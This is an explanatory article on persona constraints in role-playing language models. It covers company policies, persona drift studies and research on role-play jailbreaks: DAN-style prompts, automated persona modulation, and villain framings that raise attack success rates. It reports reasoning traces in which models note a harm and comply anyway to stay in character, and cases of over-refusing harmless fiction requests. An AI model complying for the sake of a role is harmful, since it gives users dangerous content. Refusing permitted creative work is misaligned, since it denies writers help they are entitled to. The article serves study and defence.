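# Persona constraints in role-playing language models and how to enforce them

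## What is a persona constraint, and who sets it?

Large language models are programs that continue text, and most people use them as chatbots. Users and businesses often ask these chatbots to speak as somebody else, such as a language tutor, a companion, the villain of a detective story or Abraham Lincoln. The character a model speaks as, including its traits, values, knowledge and style, is its persona. A persona constraint is a rule about which personas a model may adopt, what it must refuse while speaking as one, or when it must keep or drop one.

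The company that trains the model sets the outer limits. Within those limits, the operator (the business or developer that deploys the model) usually picks the character and describes it in a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation. Users can then ask for changes or for a different character.

Such rules conflict with some of what makes role-play worthwhile. A pirate character who keeps apologising for piracy is unconvincing. But a companion character that insists it is human can do real harm to a lonely person who has started to believe it.

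### How a chat model comes to play characters

Developers train a chat model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of mostly human writing. That writing contains many different speakers, and to predict how a sermon or a forum argument continues, the model has to learn how preachers and people arguing online write. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, describe the result as an ability to play different characters by predicting what each might say.

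The second stage, post-training, teaches the model to play one particular character. Developers show it curated conversations to imitate, reward it for the kind of replies human raters prefer, and may also train it to match a written description of how it should behave. This produces the Assistant persona, the helpful character the model plays unless someone asks for a different one.

In this view, the Assistant is itself a role. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its version of this idea the persona selection model. Under this account, post-training refines a simulated Assistant that the model could already roughly portray. Anthropic is confident that this explains an important part of how AI assistants behave, but less sure that the explanation is complete. Post-training might also give a model goals beyond producing plausible text, and the account might fit future systems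 less well. If the Assistant is one role among many, a request to play someone else competes directly with the character that received the safety training. Some limits could survive a change of role, though, if post-training changes something deeper.

An operator or a user can assign a model another role with as little as one sentence. Lu and colleagues found that three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B), when told to be a lawyer or a debugger, typically took on the role while still identifying as an AI. Other roles can displace the default Assistant persona more fully, and the researchers conclude that post-training ties a model to that persona only loosely.

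### Terms for measuring it

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer it was trained to refuse. Jailbreaks commonly use fictional framing, which places the request inside a story or an assigned role.

Testers summarise jailbreaks with the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully. If a tester sends 200 such requests and gets 30 harmful answers, the rate is 15%. This rate alone can mislead, because a model that refuses everything scores zero, so testers also need to measure over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests. In role-play, for example, a model playing a murderer in a crime novel might refuse to discuss the murder.

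Persona fidelity is how closely a model's replies match its assigned character in knowledge, style and values. Persona drift is gradual movement away from that character during a conversation.

Someone has to decide which replies count as harmful or in character, and there are usually far too many for people to read. Lu and colleagues wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles and asked the model 240 questions under every prompt, which produced 1,200 replies per role and 330,000 per model. They used an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's replies against a written rubric. The judge chose from three labels: the model fully plays the role and never mentions being an AI, it shows some of the role but still identifies as an AI, or it does not take on the role. LLM judges make mistakes, and a loosely worded rubric will give a different rate of harmful or in-character replies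 than a strict one.

Some evidence comes from the reasoning trace, the text a reasoning model generates before its final reply. A tester may find that the trace mentions that a user seems to be in real trouble, yet the model still continues in character. The trace may be an incomplete account of what produced the reply.

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. At any one layer, they form a long list. Researchers can average that list over many replies given as a pirate, then subtract the average over all roles. The result is a direction, a pattern of changes that leads from the typical role towards the pirate, and researchers can measure how far a given reply lies along it. Lu and colleagues apply the same idea to the Assistant, and their paper is named after the line that separates it from the other characters. Activation steering means changing a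 model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs, for instance by adding some amount of such a direction.

### Four kinds of constraint

Persona constraints come in four kinds, which fail in different ways and need different tests.

- An adoption limit bars the model from taking on certain personas at all. A child in a sexual scene is the plainest case.
- A content limit bars certain material inside any persona. Instructions for a weapon work equally well whether a wizard or the Assistant recites them.
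- A hold rule tells the model to keep its persona when a user pushes against it. A tutor that is supposed to give hints should not hand over the answer on the fifth complaint.
- An exit rule tells the model to drop the persona under stated conditions. The two that matter most are a sincere question whether it is an AI, and a user in crisis.

Adoption limits and content limits can partly substitute for each other. An operator worried about cruelty could ban villains outright, or allow them and restrict what they say. The ban is easier to write and to check, but it rules out most fiction. Restricting the content allows that fiction but requires judging every reply.

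Rules that tell a model to hold character conflict with content limits whenever a consistent character would say something forbidden. A master poisoner, for example, would know the dose. The model can often satisfy both rules, because it can write a convincing poisoner without giving a usable recipe, as a novelist can. The poisoner smiles and declines to share trade secrets, and the scene continues. Users tend to feel that the character has broken when the Assistant's voice suddenly returns with a paragraph about safety, which the content limit doesn't require as long as the model withholds the information.

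The conflict between hold rules and exit rules is harder, because the same words can call for either. "Are you real?" may be a line of dialogue or a sincere question from a user who has lost track of what is fiction. A despairing message may be part of the plot or express the user's own despair. The right response depends on whether the user is sincere, which the model can infer only from the text. The signs include whether the message is in the story's voice, whether the plot has led up to it, and whether it fits what the user wrote earlier.

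When it is unclear whether a user is speaking sincerely or as part of the story, there is a good case for following the exit rule and dropping the persona. Doing so by mistake spoils a scene, but staying in character by mistake can leave someone deceived, or alone with a character who treats their distress as drama. Repeated mistaken exits can still drive users away. If someone writing a grieving widow gets a crisis hotline number every third message, they will sensibly write elsewhere, perhaps in an app with no exit rule.

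### The ship's captain

In a hypothetical fantasy app for adults, the operator's system prompt tells the model to play Captain Ysolde Marr, a fifty-one-year-old who smuggles goods past a royal blockade. She is brusque and has never heard of electricity, and the operator wants her to stay that way. Over one evening, a user makes four moves.

Early on, the user asks for a flashback to the captain at fourteen and wants the flirtation from the previous scenes to continue in it. This tests an adoption limit, because the operator set up an adult, and changing the captain's age creates a different persona even if the plot gives a reason for it. The model should decline the romance, but it can still offer a flashback about the fourteen-year-old's first storm at sea.

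The blockade then closes in, and the user wants Marr to dictate a working formula for an explosive, with quantities. This request runs into the content limit because the formula would work just as well outside the story. Marr can still blow up a customs house, as long as the narration leaves out the chemistry.

The user then spends a dozen messages trying to coax Marr out of character. They insist that she is secretly sweet-natured, ask what she thinks of smartphones, and grumble when she doesn't know the word. This tests the hold rule. Marr should stay brusque and baffled, because no one is at risk and only persona fidelity is at stake. If the user says plainly that they would prefer a gentler captain, whether she should change depends on whether the operator lets customers redesign the characters.

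If the user writes late at night that they need to know whether a person is typing these replies, the exit rule applies, and the model should say in its own voice that it is an AI. The rule doesn't apply when a cabin boy in the story, having watched the captain survive a hanging, whispers to ask whether she is human. One character is asking another, so Marr may answer as darkly as she likes. The user might also write that they are "going over the side tonight". In a story set on a ship, that could be part of the plot, but it could also be a real goodbye from someone considering suicide, so it is worth stepping out of the story to ask one short question.

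### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written down

Most of these limits come from the company that trained the model, not from the captain's operator. Two companies that train models publish long documents about them.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the Model Spec as a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The current version, dated October 29, 2026, has five headings: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

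The finer ordering, which OpenAI set out in September 2025, has five levels. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list them from the top as Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. Root covers the parts of the Spec that nobody can override in any conversation. "Developer" is OpenAI's word for the operator. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 text with its predecessor and found the hierarchy and the red lines essentially unchanged. Users can still override user-level principles by asking explicitly, while guidelines are weak defaults that context alone can override. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, most of the rules are adjustable in this way, but OpenAI keeps firm limits where people need protection.

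This ordering resolves many of the conflicts in the Captain Marr example. Her name, temper and ignorance of smartphones are developer instructions, so they take precedence over a user's repeated requests to change them. Root rules take precedence over the operator's instructions, so no system prompt can permit what OpenAI has forbidden at that level. The ordering cannot establish whether someone who claims to be the operator really is.

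In October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model, even when they see it as a companion. The operator of a companion app cannot switch off a root-level section. The same update extended the guidance on self-harm to signs of delusion and mania. The model should acknowledge the user's feelings without reinforcing ungrounded beliefs, so a character scripted to agree with everything the user believes would conflict with this guidance. For users aged 13 to 17, principles from December 2025 require the model to refuse immersive role-play that is sexualised, violent or about self-harm. OpenAI also lists romantic role-play among the areas where its safeguards for teenagers call for extra care. A further update on August 18, 2026 clarified which relational interactions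 are appropriate for teens.

The October 2026 revision also addresses fictional scenarios in which a model takes actions. According to the text Mowshowitz quotes, the model should by default treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation. For example, a model playing a hacker with access to a live computer should assume that its commands have real effects on that computer.

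OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance, including passages on kindness, curiosity and love of humanity, which is a more disputed change. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity was never a matter of style. The objection has some force for personas, because those passages described the default character that a model is supposed to return to when it leaves a role.

Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published on January 21, 2026, which describes the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. Anthropic writes that the document plays a crucial role in training and has final authority over the company's other guidance. The company says it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to laying down strict rules, but the constitution includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on meaningful help with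 bioweapons attacks (Fortune, 2026).

The constitution lets operators give Claude another name and personality, but they may not use the persona to remove its principles. Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a good actor, who makes ethical choices about which parts to play and whose values stay the same from part to part. Claude should trust Anthropic, operators and users in roughly that order, but users keep some protections that no operator can remove. For example, when a life is at risk, Claude should point the user to emergency services or basic safety information, whatever the system prompt says.

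Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a separate rule on AI disclosure. Claude must never deceive people into thinking they are talking with a person, and must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, even while playing a different AI character. The word "sincerely" matters here, as it does with the cabin boy's whisper, because Anthropic does not count statements as lies when they are made inside a role-play that the user has set up. Anthropic's usage policy, which binds operators and not the model, adds another requirement. The version that took effect in September 2025 required customer-facing chatbots to disclose that users were dealing with an AI, so the captain's app would have to say so before anyone asked.

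### Where the two companies differ

The two documents differ most in the form of their rules. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's text as principles and rules of action and Anthropic's as an appeal to character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened the gap. When Captain Marr gets an odd request, a model following the Spec has to work out who gave which instruction and at what level, while a model following the constitution has to decide whether it can play this part and still act on its own values. An operator can predict the outcome more easily under the Spec, provided somebody foresaw the case. The constitution's approach can handle a case nobody foresaw, but the operator may not know beforehand which requests the model will refuse. The contrast is only partial, because OpenAI now also asks for good judgment where instructions run out, and Anthropic also has absolute prohibitions.

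Anthropic explicitly forbids its model from denying that it is an AI, even when it is playing a persona. Under OpenAI's honesty value, as Newsroom America reports it, the model should be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. A model playing a captain would plainly violate that value too if it told a sincere user that it was human, but this follows from a general principle rather than an explicit rule about personas. OpenAI has gone into more detail than Anthropic on companionship, delusion and role-play with teenagers.

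Neither document guarantees how a model will behave during a role-play. According to Constantin, OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) stated that rules for the model's behaviour cannot remove every risk by themselves, and described the Spec as one part of a wider safety strategy.

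## How well do models stay in character?

A persona in a system prompt tends to fade as a conversation gets longer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs* by having two copies of one chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as one calling for constant joy or one calling for replies in French. For each round, the researchers then replaced the partner's message with a fixed test question and ran a short program on the new answer, such as one that estimates how much of it is in French. Across 200 conversations between randomly paired prompts, Llama 2 70B, a popular open model at the time, drifted significantly within the eight rounds and even began to follow its partner's instructions.

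Li and colleagues suspected that the drift came from attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text when it generates the next token (a word or piece of a word). The weights always add up to 1, so a longer conversation spreads the same total over more text. In a smaller Llama 2 model, they added up the weights on the system prompt. The prompt's share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. The drop coincided with the drift, but that doesn't prove it was the cause.

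The proposed remedy, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share of the model's attention. If that share is π, the method replaces it with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights so that the total is still 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model then keeps to its persona better but does worse on a general knowledge exam. For the same drop in exam score, split-softmax maintained the persona at least as well as repeating the system prompt before the user's messages. Repetition worked better late in the conversation, but it used up much of the model's context window.

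These figures are dated, since Llama 2 came out in 2023, but newer models still drift. Many of the test prompts also concerned languages, answer formats or memorised facts rather than characters.

### Over a hundred rounds

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested seven models: two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the vain hunter Gaston, the vampire Lestat, the computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, a clueless office manager. Each character had two kinds of conversation, both more than 100 rounds long. In one, an interviewer asked about the character's childhood, fears and favourite books. In the other, the user asked questions taken from real chatbot users, who wanted help with ordinary things such as a shortbread recipe or a four-day trip to Lyon.

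The researchers recorded each 100-round conversation once, because generating a new one for every test question would have cost too much. They cut each recording at ten evenly spaced points, from no conversation to the full length, and placed each truncated version before each test question, as if the user had asked it next. Only the history differs between versions of a question, so any change in the answers comes from the history.

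The models' grasp of the character's background, their speaking style and their consistency all declined, and the decline was steeper when the user wanted recipes and itineraries. On questions about the character's own life and expertise, though, the decline was about the same in both kinds of conversation. Larger models declined less, but the decline was statistically significant even for the largest.

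As the characters faded, the models drifted back towards their default behaviour. On a standard personality questionnaire, their answers moved away from the character's known traits and towards the answers the same model gave with no persona. By the last round, the researchers also found 41% fewer of the word patterns that set a character's replies apart from ordinary ones, such as Gaston's "Magnificent". Luz de Araujo and colleagues think the growing conversation dilutes the persona description, which is close to the 2024 explanation. Models can also drift away from their default, and Lu and colleagues found that emotional conversations can pull a model out of its Assistant persona.

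When a model playing a tutor who is supposed to give hints returns to its default behavior, the failure is hard to notice because the student gets a correct, friendly, complete answer.

However, operators shouldn't always want a high fidelity score, because a perfect score in this study would include some bad behaviour. The system prompt told the models never to reveal that they were an AI, even if someone asked directly, and the judge took off points for out-of-character remarks. But the ordinary user questions included "Who made you?" and a request for help from someone feeling a little down. A model that dropped the character to answer either one could lose points for doing what an exit rule requires. This scoring probably doesn't explain the decline, because the researchers ran every conversation in two different orders.

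### When losing character makes a model safer

The same study included XSTest, a safety test with 450 questions. Some only sound dangerous, like asking how to kill a Python script (a running program), while others are worded similarly but are harmful. At the start of a conversation, models with a persona answered more of the harmful questions and refused more of the harmless ones than the same models did without a persona.

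As the conversations went on, the models refused more of the harmful questions, until their refusal rate was close to the no-persona baseline. For example, Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, answered a question about killing someone painfully when that question came first, but refused to answer it after 102 rounds of interview.

So a model can become safer by losing its character. An operator who tracked only the refusal rate would see an improvement and might not notice that the model had stopped playing Lestat. Conversely, if an operator repeats the system prompt to maintain the persona, some of the early willingness to answer harmful questions might return, though Luz de Araujo and colleagues did not test this. Fidelity and safety therefore need separate measures, taken at several points in a conversation, because a combined score could stay flat while one rises and the other falls. The models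 were also worse at following ordinary instructions while in character, and this gap narrowed mainly because the character faded.

Over-refusal increased as the interviews went on. Gemma 3 27B, playing the witch Mary Sibley, at first gave atmospheric advice on how to stage a massacre for a television show. After 102 rounds it refused to help, even for a fictional show. Over-refusal did not increase in the task-oriented conversations, where the models often gave a plain explanation when they would have refused in an interview. Some refusals arguably suit the character, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing the sarcastic teenager Juno MacGuff, would not give out Minnie Mouse's home address.

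The LLM judge was fairly reliable on refusals. When one of the researchers checked a sample by hand, the judge agreed on 98% of refusals, but on only 58% of comparisons of general answer quality. The larger weakness is that the users were scripted, so they never reacted to what the character said and asked harmful questions without any lead-up. The results therefore provide little evidence of how models would respond to a user who spends fifty rounds working a harmful request into the plot.

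### Sounding like a character and acting like one

Most of these tests score what characters say. *THEATRON* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests what they do in a simulated stock market. It gave four models the persona of an overconfident, loss-averse or herd-following investor. On each of 102 trading days, the model received the price, the news, company filings and the result of its last decision, then chose to buy, hold or sell.

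To test whether the personas lasted, Wang and colleagues divided the average distance between runs of different personas by the average distance between repeated runs of the same persona. A high ratio suggests that the characters are stable and distinct. But a model that reduces the loss-averse investor to "always hold" will also get a high ratio, because that persona's runs are identical to each other and different from those of other personas. The researchers therefore also checked how varied the actions were.

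The personas did change how the models traded. But some of the apparent stability came from this kind of collapse into one habit, and in other cases the actions varied but switched erratically. Giving the model a worked example, asking it to reason step by step or (for one model) fine-tuning it changed the behaviour but did not reliably fix either problem. Each daily prompt combined the persona description with that day's information, so the main cause is probably not that a long conversation diluted the persona. The models seem to have trouble turning a description of a temperament into a way of making decisions, which matters for games and for simulations of how people behave.

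Characters may also have reasons to hide what they are like. In *MafiaPersona*, seven models play Mafia, a party game in which players try to work out who is secretly on the killers' side. Each model has a persona, and revealing its traits in speech puts the player at a disadvantage. A highly neurotic persona still made players more nervous in all five model families tested, by 1.8 to 4.1 standard deviations, a very large effect. Other traits were harder to see. About two thirds of the 102 predictions registered in advance came true. Two independent ways of identifying a player's persona agreed only 26.7% of the time, against 20% by chance.

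The researchers also compared what the models said with 697 reasoning traces and found that some traits showed up in the reasoning but not in the speech. In a game like this that may be good role-play, because a nervous player who wants to survive would try to seem calm, but a judge who sees only the speech would mark the model down for it.

### Characters who are supposed to change

A calm person who is insulted twenty times in a row does not answer the last insult as politely as the first. *Beyond Static Persona Consistency* (Qi, Zhang et al., 2026) describes two ways models get this wrong. Some keep repeating the same courteous reply, and others break character entirely. The researchers want an introverted character to move gradually from politeness to cold withdrawal.

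In one study, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.2 played five invented characters in conversations of 100 to 150 turns, mainly in Chinese. The characters met with successes and then setbacks, such as public criticism. With an ordinary fixed description of the character, the models averaged 0.95 out of 1 for keeping its stable traits but only 0.57 for showing a fitting emotion. The character collapsed completely in 1.1% of replies overall, but in 9.5% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet played an extrovert.

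Qi and colleagues then built a system that updates a score of the character's mood, stress and sense of purpose after each event and rewrites replies that fail a consistency check. With this system, the emotion score rose to 0.98. The comparison is biased towards their system, because the plain models' mood setting was fixed at neutral whatever happened to the character. Still, the plain models' low starting score suggests that they were better at keeping a character's identity consistent than at tracking the character's experiences.

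A character's values can also change over a novel. *ARCANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asks the same question at different points in a story. In one example, a former bully contacts Harry Potter ten years later to ask for help. The Harry of the first book should refuse, but a much later Harry should agree. The dataset has 4,854 test scenarios, built on 570 character arcs for 87 characters from 19 novels.

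The researchers tested six models on five of the novels, after human readers had checked the arcs. Every model did best when its prompt included the character's arc up to the current chapter, beating the next best kind of background, such as chapter summaries or retrieved passages, by 2.2 to 8.4 points on a 100-point scale. The advantage was largest in scenes far from the source text. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the arc added only half a point on scenes from the novel, where the model could retrieve the passage itself, but 7.7 points when the character was moved to another era. An arc belonging to another character from the same novel gave no improvement in the two models that had gained most from the right one, so the arc's layout alone does not explain the gain.

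For two of the three models that Song and colleagues examined more closely, a brief note naming the character's current phase worked almost as well as the full arc. Training on the arcs helped further, raising a 32-billion-parameter model from 50.0 to 68.2 points after several stages that ended in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well. However, the same automated process wrote both the arcs in the prompts and the reference answers, so a model given the arc may partly be matching that process's interpretation of the novel.

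This complicates the hold rule for operators. If Captain Marr is gentler after fifty scenes, the character may have grown, or the model may have drifted back towards its default. A tester can tell which happened only if someone has written down how she is meant to change and what should cause the change.

### Villains who are not bad enough

Models play some characters badly from the first line, rather than drifting out of character later. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called Moral RolePlay, which sorts fictional characters into four moral levels. The test set has 800 characters, 200 from each level. The prompt tells the model that it is an expert actor, describes the character and sets a scene. For instance, Jean Valjean must decide whether to let an innocent man suffer in his place, and the boy king Joffrey Baratheon faces a hungry, hostile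 crowd.

LLM raters listed every inconsistency in the performance and gave each a severity from 1 to 5. The score is

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the severities, M is the worst single one and T is the number of turns the character speaks. A character with two lapses, of severity 3 and 1, over six turns would get 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.6.

| Level | Characters | Share of the full dataset | Average score |
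|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moral paragons | 23.6% | 3.21 |
| 2 | Flawed but good | 46.3% | 3.14 |
| 3 | Egoists | 27.5% | 2.71 |
| 4 | Villains | 2.6% | 2.62 |

Scores fall at every step from paragon to villain, but nearly three quarters of the drop comes between the flawed-but-good characters and the egoists. The further drop from egoists to villains is very small. Egoists are slightly more common in the dataset than paragons, so rarity in fiction is not a good explanation. Rewording the prompt from first to third person made little difference, and letting the models reason before they replied did not improve the villains' scores. However, the scoring gives a bonus for turns, which could distort the comparison if some types of character systematically speak more than others. Four extra turns add 0.6, about as much as the whole gap between paragons and villains.

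In the longer 2025 preprint of their paper, Yi and colleagues break down the villains' penalties by trait. Hypocritical, deceitful and selfish characters had the largest penalties. In one scene from a fantasy novel, the queen Maeve tries to charm her way into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning switched on, turned the scene into a shouting match in which Maeve gives away valuable information and Erawan threatens her. GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, wrote a tense exchange of veiled provocations. Claude made the villains more openly aggressive but lost their cunning.

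Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which rewards honesty and helpfulness and so makes it harder to play characters who have neither. This is plausible, and models' trouble with egoists fits it well, but the other evidence is mixed. Claude models, which the researchers treat as strongly safety-trained, ranked much lower for villains than for general chat, with Claude Opus 4.1 placing 16th of 18. But DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max ranked even lower, and the researchers did not directly measure how strict each model's training was. In the preprint's figures for the most common traits, loyalty had a higher penalty than cruelty among villains, and a high penalty even among paragons. Some of the difficulty may be that certain traits, good or bad, are hard to portray in a short scene. A cleaner test would compare the same model before and after safety training.

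### How convincing should a villain be?

Fiction needs villains who could plausibly fool someone. If a manipulator shouts, the reader can't see why anyone trusted him, and the victim seems foolish. Yi and colleagues argue that a model that can't portray selfish or deceitful people is also a poor tool for simulating how people deal with each other. For example, someone learning to recognise con artists gets little practice if the simulated one is obviously dishonest.

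Over-refusal is a further problem. A writer staging a massacre for television needs camera angles, silence and aftermath, none of which would help a murderer. If the refusal comes after a hundred rounds, as it did with Mary Sibley, the writer has already put an evening into the character. A refusal is at least visible, so the writer can rephrase or go elsewhere. A flattened villain is easier to miss because the model appears to have done what was asked, and it would get a perfect score on a test that counts only refusals.

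One reason for caution is that a villain in a chat may be talking to the user, not to other characters as in a novel. A model that gets better at false affection and plausible excuses could use them on a lonely person who came for company. Models with a persona also answered more harmful questions at the start of a conversation, when their fidelity was highest. That held on average for a set of characters that included a well-meaning office manager, so the problem isn't specific to villains. Yi and colleagues scored only fidelity, so their results don't show whether GLM-4.6 also gives away more dangerous information when it plays a villain well.

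The case for making models better at playing villains seems stronger than the case against it, as long as content limits stay in place. The traits models play worst, such as hypocrisy and selfishness, rarely require anything those limits forbid. Manipulation of the user is a harder risk to manage, because a convincing performance is itself the harm. An operator could reasonably let a villain deceive other characters in a scene the user is directing, but be much stricter about a villain who courts the user personally, night after night.

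## Why can a story or an assigned role weaken a refusal?

Playing a character gives a model no new knowledge. If it can dictate a working formula for an explosive as Captain Marr, it can also do so as the Assistant, which developers have trained to decline such requests. Yet Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models with a persona answered more harmful questions than the same models without one. A model might fail to recognize that a request inside a story is harmful, or it might recognize the harm and answer anyway. Two research teams tested these explanations in 2026, one by studying reasoning traces and the other by measuring activations, and both found more support for the second.

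### From shared prompts to automated ones

The best-known early role-play jailbreaks, such as "DAN" (short for "do anything now"), were prompts that users copied from each other to make a chatbot play an AI with no restrictions. Writing a new one took patience, because models often declined the role itself. Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, automated the work by having GPT-4 invent the characters and write the instructions for playing them. Across 43 kinds of harm, the share of harmful answers rose from 0.23% to 42.5% in GPT-4, from 1.4% to 61.0% in Claude 2, and from 0.23% to 35.9% in the open model Vicuna-33B. The true rates were probably higher, since the automatic classifier missed about a third of the harmful answers in a hand-labelled sample.

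Three of the most affected categories were xenophobia, disinformation and sexism, at 81% to 96%. Much of the harm in these categories comes from opinions the character voices, and a novelist might have a good reason to ask for a bigot's speech. Shah and colleagues counted both as harmful, but writing such a speech is a different failure from explaining how to make a drug. They left their prompts out of the paper and warned the companies before publishing.

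Developers now defend against jailbreaks in layers. OpenAI trains its models to refuse, runs safety classifiers alongside them and looks for abuse afterwards. With GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of cyber abuse and extended its coverage of jailbreaks that automated testing had found.

### Some sensitivity to framing is right

Framing can strongly affect whether a model refuses a request, and a good assistant should take some account of it. *DeflectBench* (2026) tested four models, including Claude and GPT, by requesting rhetorical fallacies about 80 claims in seven different framings. Average refusal rates varied much less by claim, from 19.3% to 30.3%, than by framing. GPT refused nearly everything in one framing, while all four models refused almost nothing in another. In that permissive framing, however, between 89% and 99% of the answers explicitly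 labelled the fallacy, which makes them useful for learning to recognise bad arguments and less useful for deceiving people.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) placed identical text inside twelve tasks, for a total of 3,725 prompts, and found that models' refusals also depended on the task. Refusing to continue a harmful text is easier to defend than refusing to pick out its keywords, because the continuation could repeat the harm.

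So a model is wrong to let a story or role weaken its refusal when that framing doesn't change what someone could do with the answer, as with Captain Marr's explosive.

### Heroes and rogues

Qin, Lian and colleagues (*Knowing-but-Doing*, 2026) tested whether the effect depends on who the character is. Their benchmark, MD-Trace, uses 80 characters from Moral RolePlay, 20 at each of its four moral levels. They paired each character with five harmful requests that suited it, and people checked all 400 pairings for plausibility. Eight models received the requests in three forms: alone, with a description of the character added, and rewritten as a scene for that character to act in. An LLM judged whether the models complied, and its judgments agreed well with human labels on 200 sampled answers (κ = 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

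The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The first column of figures is for the request alone, and the others are for the full scene.

| Model | No character | Paragon | Flawed but good | Egoist | Villain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32 | 21 | 33 | 85 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46 | 16 | 27 | 78 | 84 |
| Qwen3-32B | 58 | 16 | 27 | 84 | 86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49 | 14 | 27 | 71 | 74 |
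| Llama 3.1 70B | 56 | 19 | 35 | 76 | 57 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro Character | 62 | 25 | 36 | 63 | 77 |
| CoSER-8B | 4 | 12 | 17 | 40 | 40 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11 | 8 | 3 | 15 | 4 |

The rates with no character are already high for most models, probably because the requests came from a collection that uses persuasive wording. Compared with those rates, playing a moral paragon made seven of the eight models safer. This is probably because a model writes what its character would plausibly say, and in the stories it learned from, Hermione Granger doesn't help with fraud. Her character therefore favours refusal, as the model's safety training does. The Joker's character conflicts with that training, and most of these models usually answered as the Joker would.

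For villains, the description alone accounted for most of the increase. Qwen3-32B's rate rose from 58% to 90% with the description and to 86% with the full scene. DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 46% to 75% with the description and to 84% with the scene. The two models differed more on paragons. The description accounted for all of the change in DeepSeek-V3.2, while Qwen3-32B's rate fell from 58% to 40% with the description and to 16% with the scene.

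Each character received requests that suited it, so Qin and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to check whether the villains' requests were easier. Without a character, the model answered 60% of the paragons' requests and the same share of the villains'. The researchers then swapped the two sets. Paragons complied with 18% of the villains' requests, while villains complied with 59% of the requests in each set. The overall rates in this check differ from those in the main experiment, but the gap between good and bad characters remains.

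The share of harmful requests that models answer rises most between the flawed-but-good characters and the egoists. For Qwen3-32B, it rises 57 points there, compared with 2 points between egoists and villains. Averaged over all eight models, the rates for egoists and villains are about equal, at 64% and 63%. Yi and colleagues found that acting quality also drops most between the flawed-but-good characters and the egoists. The egoists include Han Solo and Jack Sparrow, whom few operators would consider dangerous, and a smuggler like Captain Marr would probably belong with them. Banning villains but allowing charming rogues therefore leaves most of the problem in place. A kind character isn't a complete safeguard either, since most models still answered between 14% and 25% of the harmful requests when playing paragons.

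Two models do not fit the pattern. CoSER-8B, which its developers tuned for role-play, became less safe with every type of character, though it started from a very low rate. GPT-OSS-20B refused nearly everything, but it also scored very low on persona fidelity, so it may have stayed safe because it wasn't really playing the part.

The study can't show whether playing a role more faithfully makes a model less safe, because its fidelity scores are inconsistent. Qwen3-8B averages 0.39 out of 1 in the main experiment but about 0.95 in a later one that used the same scoring rubric and cases from the same benchmark.

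### Noticing the risk and going ahead

Qin and colleagues could examine reasoning traces from four of the models. For every villain scene, the judge checked whether the trace described the request as harmful and whether it included an argument that the model had to comply to stay true to the character.

| Model | Noted the risk | Justified complying by the role | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.6% | 89.9% | 83.8% |
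| Qwen3-32B | 66.0% | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.1% | 93.9% | 73.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.9% | 17.2% | 4.0% |

The researchers take their categories from the psychologist Albert Bandura, who described how people excuse their own harmful conduct. They looked for eight kinds of excuse and found mostly one, moral justification. Bandura used that term for presenting harm as serving a higher purpose, but the researchers apply it more loosely to treating loyalty to the role as a duty. The excuse that nobody gets hurt because it is only a story appeared in just 4.5% of traces on average.

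The traces suggest that these models treat staying in character as an obligation that outweighs the content limit, so reminding them that a usable answer has effects outside the story may not be enough. An operator who adds a hold rule such as "never break character" to a system prompt may strengthen the reasoning that leads to the harmful answer. The rule is safer if it also states that the character can refuse.

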